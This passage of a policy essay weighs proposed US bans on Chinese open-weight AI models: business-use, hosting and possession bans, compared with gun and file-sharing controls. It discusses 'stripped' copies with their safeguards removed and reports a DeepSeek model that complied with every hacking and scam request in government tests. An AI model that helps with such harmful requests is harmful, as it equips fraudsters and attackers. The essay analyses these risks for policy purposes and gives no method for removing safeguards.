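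Because importing is different from owning, a copy already on an American computer when the ban began would probably have stayed legal. It is unclear whether downloading a Chinese model from an American website would count as importing. The maximum penalty would be the same for an ordinary copy and a stripped one, so the bill has the weakness that flat bans have under Stigler's theory.

*The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argues that the bill defines AI so broadly that it covers practically all software. Chinese engineers have contributed to PyTorch and NumPy, free programs that much of the world's AI depends on, so American companies that use them could break the law without knowing it. Gupta and Reddie also doubt that the government could enforce the ban, because the Justice and Commerce Department teams that would do so were already very small.

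Senator Hawley's office said in *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* that his bill aimed to protect American economic superiority and stop helping Chinese innovation. A ban could achieve that aim even if every fraudster kept a copy of the model. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

### Bans inside the government

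Congress has passed narrower rules in its annual defence legislation. The main one, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, required the Defense Department to order the removal of AI made by DeepSeek, or by the related investment firm High Flyer, from its systems within 30 days. Contractors may not use this AI in work for the department, though they can still use it for other customers. The department can make exceptions for purposes such as research and testing.

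The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section as a ban on AI from China generally, but the text only requires the Secretary of Defense to consider excluding other Chinese models. A separate section of the act requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

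Other parts of the government have more freedom to use Chinese models. In September 2026, Reuters found that a government website was using a model from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations. The following month, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop all federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) points out that the bill would also apply to American software built on those models.

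The Senate's draft defence act for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's ban to ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The ban would also cover models made by altering or merging theirs, including stripped copies and commercial products such as Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Anysphere built on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. To comply, a contractor would need to know which models its suppliers had started from.

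By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence act and a Senate committee had approved its own, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The wider Pentagon ban was still only a proposal. A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones had advanced in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), but it was also still a proposal.

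### What officials considered after Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which the company says makes it the largest open model in the world. It quickly reached the top of a popular ranking of models for web programming. Zhang (2026) reports in a state-run newspaper article, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, that Chinese experts doubted anyone could enforce a ban and saw American talk of one as a sign of anxiety about losing a monopoly.

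Talk of a ban started with Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which reported that Kimi's success had revived efforts to restrict Chinese models. The options it described dated from 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. Security officials considered issuing an official warning about Chinese developers. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

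Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation had stopped all of these plans. Some had since left, but the administration still did not adopt a ban. Later that week it defended open-weight models in general but accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that stole technology this way. In August the White House left open models out of its voluntary safety framework, which Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes as a hands-off approach.

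The Entity List might do less than its supporters expect, because listing a company evidently does not by itself stop Americans from using its published weights. Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a company's models without a licence, but Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes the list as a restriction on exports to a company and notes that Zhipu is already on it. The American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have nevertheless integrated Zhipu's models, and people were still sharing versions of its GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face in the autumn of 2026.

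Listing Moonshot could still make large companies more cautious. Kimi K3's licence requires any business that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. A cloud company's lawyers might refuse to sign such an agreement with a listed company, while a person running K3 privately would not need one.

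The Commerce Department could act more directly by using its rules on foreign technology to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese servers, according to Just Security. The department used those rules in 2024 against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and in 2025 against connected cars with Chinese technology.

By November the administration was considering a much milder measure, which would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. The aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters' sources did not make clear whether the idea had much support. The government had not yet restricted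 or punished any Chinese AI company over the models themselves.

A disclosure rule would pressure firms with a reputation to protect but would not affect anyone who uses a model secretly. Just Security argues that a label would mean little to customers unless the government also published thorough tests of the models.

China may also restrict the supply of its open-weight models. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not withdraw any model that people can download today. Future open releases that use a listed technology would need a licence, which would involve a simplified procedure. If China refused some of those licences, Americans could lose access to new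 models even without a US ban.

### What the two sides are arguing about

On 24 July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other American companies published a letter defending open-weight models. They urged the government to support American open models and warned that "premature restrictions" could reduce competition or send innovation abroad (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Supporters argue that open models make AI cheaper and let companies keep data on their own servers. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because people who run open models need chips.

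David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. A source close to the administration told Axios that these laboratories or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. Anthropic replied in its July statement that it had never advocated such a ban. Both accounts could be true, since the source did not name the laboratories or allies.

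Amodei, who wrote the statement, worries most about an authoritarian government building more powerful AI than the United States has and using it for military dominance or repression. Whether American businesses use Chinese models doesn't affect that danger, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. He would instead keep advanced chips out of China and act against large-scale distillation.

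His second worry is misuse, and he objects that a ban on business use would miss the bad actors. He agrees with much of the industry letter, including its claim that open models strengthen competition, but not with its claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Requiring tests still raises the question of whether to ban models that fail. MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea, but he argues that mandatory tests would have no force unless the government outlawed the models that failed. Amodei does not say in his statement what should happen to a Chinese open-weight model that fails, or to one that its developer publishes without testing. He does acknowledge that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's cooperation.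 MacCarthy also wants such cooperation, and thinks the United States could encourage it by allowing only models that pass into the American market.

Neither proposal settles which version of a model to test. If examiners test the version the developer released, a dangerous model could pass because it refuses harmful requests, and anyone could then remove its safeguards. Testing a version without safeguards better shows what criminals could do, but a very capable open model might fail however well its developer had trained it to refuse. MacCarthy replies that developers should still include safeguards even though people can remove them. That is a good reason to require safeguards, but it does little to justify relying on them when deciding whether to allow a model.

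Tests suggest that Chinese models readily help with harmful requests even before anyone alters them. According to Just Security, one DeepSeek model tested by CAISI complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. But British and American government testers found the newest Chinese model, Kimi K3, significantly weaker at cyberattacks than other leading models.

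### Guns and files

MacCarthy's comparison with gun laws is useful because researchers have studied how outlaws get guns where the law forbids them.

*Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) examined illegal gun sales in Chicago, which had banned most new handguns since 1982. The study used interviews with gang members, gun dealers, thieves, police and others, surveys of people under arrest, and official records. It found that criminals had a surprisingly hard time buying guns. A gun worth $50 to $100 on the legal market cost roughly $250 to $400 on the street. Many buyers had to pay a broker and wait about a week, and around a third of the brokers' deals fell through.

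The researchers attribute these difficulties mainly to the market being illegal and having few buyers and sellers. Buyers and sellers could not advertise, and each had reason to fear that the other was dishonest or working for the police. Gangs had better access to guns, but their leaders mostly limited them to members and often lent them with conditions.

This is good evidence against the idea that criminals can always get what the law forbids, but weaker evidence about the handgun ban itself. The interviews took place about two decades after the ban began, so they could not show what criminals had paid for guns before it. Police attention and low gun ownership in the area could also have made guns scarce.

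A model file is much harder to make scarce than a gun. A person who shares a model keeps his own copy and can supply thousands of people at almost no cost, while a dealer has to replace each gun he sells. Anyone can download a file from a stranger in another country, without the in-person meeting that buying a gun usually requires. Free copies would also prevent the high prices that Chicago's criminals paid for guns. Earlier bans on things people could copy, such as the image models that Civitai deleted, made them harder to find but not expensive.

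As in the Chicago market, buyers might hesitate because they can't trust the seller. A stripped model from an unknown website may contain malicious software or be a weaker model under a famous name. But many people would trust a well-known redistributor, and anyone can check that a copy is identical to the original if the developer has published its digital fingerprint. This check doesn't work for a stripped copy, which has no official version to match, so buyers would have to rely on the reputation of the person who made it.

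The largest models also resemble guns more than small ones do, because they need scarce hardware. Even with each parameter compressed to four bits, Kimi K3 would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly ninety times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. Most people who want to use it at a practical speed have to rent servers or pay someone else to run it. This supports MacCarthy's argument that American law can reach misusers through cloud companies. However, the argument doesn't cover the many smaller models that run on a laptop, and a criminal could rent servers from a foreign company.

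### Three forms of ban

The proposals would affect different people depending on whether they forbid business use, hosting or possession. The table lists the most likely responses to each form of ban and the strength of the evidence for each response.

| | Ban on business use | Ban on hosting | Ban on possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would stop | Most established companies (good evidence) | Casual users and many newcomers (fair evidence) | Companies, and some individuals while they expect enforcement (fair evidence) |
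| Who would stay | Private users, including criminals, because the rule would not cover them (follows from the rule) | People who already have copies or know a foreign site (good evidence) | People who think they will not be caught (fair evidence) |
| Who might convert | Very few (inference) | Newcomers who find stripped copies while looking for ordinary ones (inference from other products) | Hobbyists who no longer care about rules (guess) |

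The safest prediction is that companies would comply with a ban. Netscape and Microsoft obeyed the encryption controls, and Danish workers whose employers banned chatbots used them far less than others did. Airbnb could probably comply without much trouble, since it told Reuters that its AI already runs overwhelmingly on American models. Other companies would find it harder. In July 2026 Axios described powerful American alternatives as limited, although the start-up Reflection AI has since released an open-weight model called Beam.

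A ban on business use alone would therefore have the result shown in the last row of the earlier table, where many ordinary users stop using the model but everyone with a stripped copy continues. Amodei is right that such a rule would do almost nothing to reduce misuse. It could also do some harm by taking useful tools from defenders.

But his argument depends on what counts as business use. Criminals often get their models from legitimate businesses, though they rarely run one themselves. If the ban also forbade American companies to distribute the weights or rent out servers for running them, it would affect misusers indirectly. MacCarthy has the better argument on this point, but it is an argument for a ban on hosting.

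Some evidence suggests that a hosting ban on Chinese models would deter people who give up after one failed search, provided that it covered all the large American hosts. After Civitai banned models of real people, researchers could find far fewer new ones in public, but hundreds of deleted models remained available to anyone who knew where to look. British internet users turned to legal services only when providers blocked many piracy sites at once.

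A U.S. ban on Chinese open-weight models would probably not reach the companies that publish them. Moonshot and Alibaba could keep publishing from China, as foreign firms kept supplying encryption in the 1990s, and Americans could reach their sites unless the government blocked those too. Americans could also legally get models stripped of their safeguards, since most of these derive from Western models. A fraudster who lost access to a stripped Qwen could switch to a stripped Llama within minutes. The ban would hinder him only if the Chinese model was much better.

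Cloud companies could effectively block the use of Kimi K3 and other very large models, but only if they knew what their customers were running. A company that sells ready-made access to K3 could stop offering it, but one that only rents out servers would have to inspect them or wait for a tip. Some customers would move to servers abroad, where American investigators would find it harder to obtain records.

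A hosting ban also carries the most plausible risk of converting ordinary users to stripped models, which have had their refusals removed. Someone looking for the ordinary Qwen would no longer find it on Hugging Face and might end up on a site where stripped versions were just as prominent. When China blocked Instagram, roughly one extra person tweeted for every ten who kept posting on Instagram. If one in ten of the people who kept seeking Qwen took up a stripped copy, the conversion rate would exceed the 7.9% that cancels the ban's benefit in the main example from the beginning. However, most people find joining another social network far more attractive than removing a model's refusals, so the true rate is likely to be lower. Making unaltered American models easy to find on Hugging Face would lower it further.

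No current proposal clearly bans possession. The Hawley bill comes closest, though it would probably not apply to existing copies. Companies would comply with a possession ban for the same reasons they would comply with a ban on business use. Individuals are harder to predict, but Sweden's file-sharing law suggests that many would stop using the models at first and that the effect would fade if no cases went to court. A person who runs a model at home is harder to identify than a file-sharer, so the effect might fade even faster.

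Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* warns that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Finding every copy would be nearly impossible, but prosecutors would not need to. They could add a possession charge when police investigating fraud found a banned model on a suspect's computer. This would punish some dangerous users, though mainly after they had done the harm.

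The threat of 20 years in prison would still frighten many harmless people, such as students and independent researchers, who have little to gain from keeping one model. A few might keep it in secret and stop caring whether its safeguards were intact, but nobody has measured how common this is.
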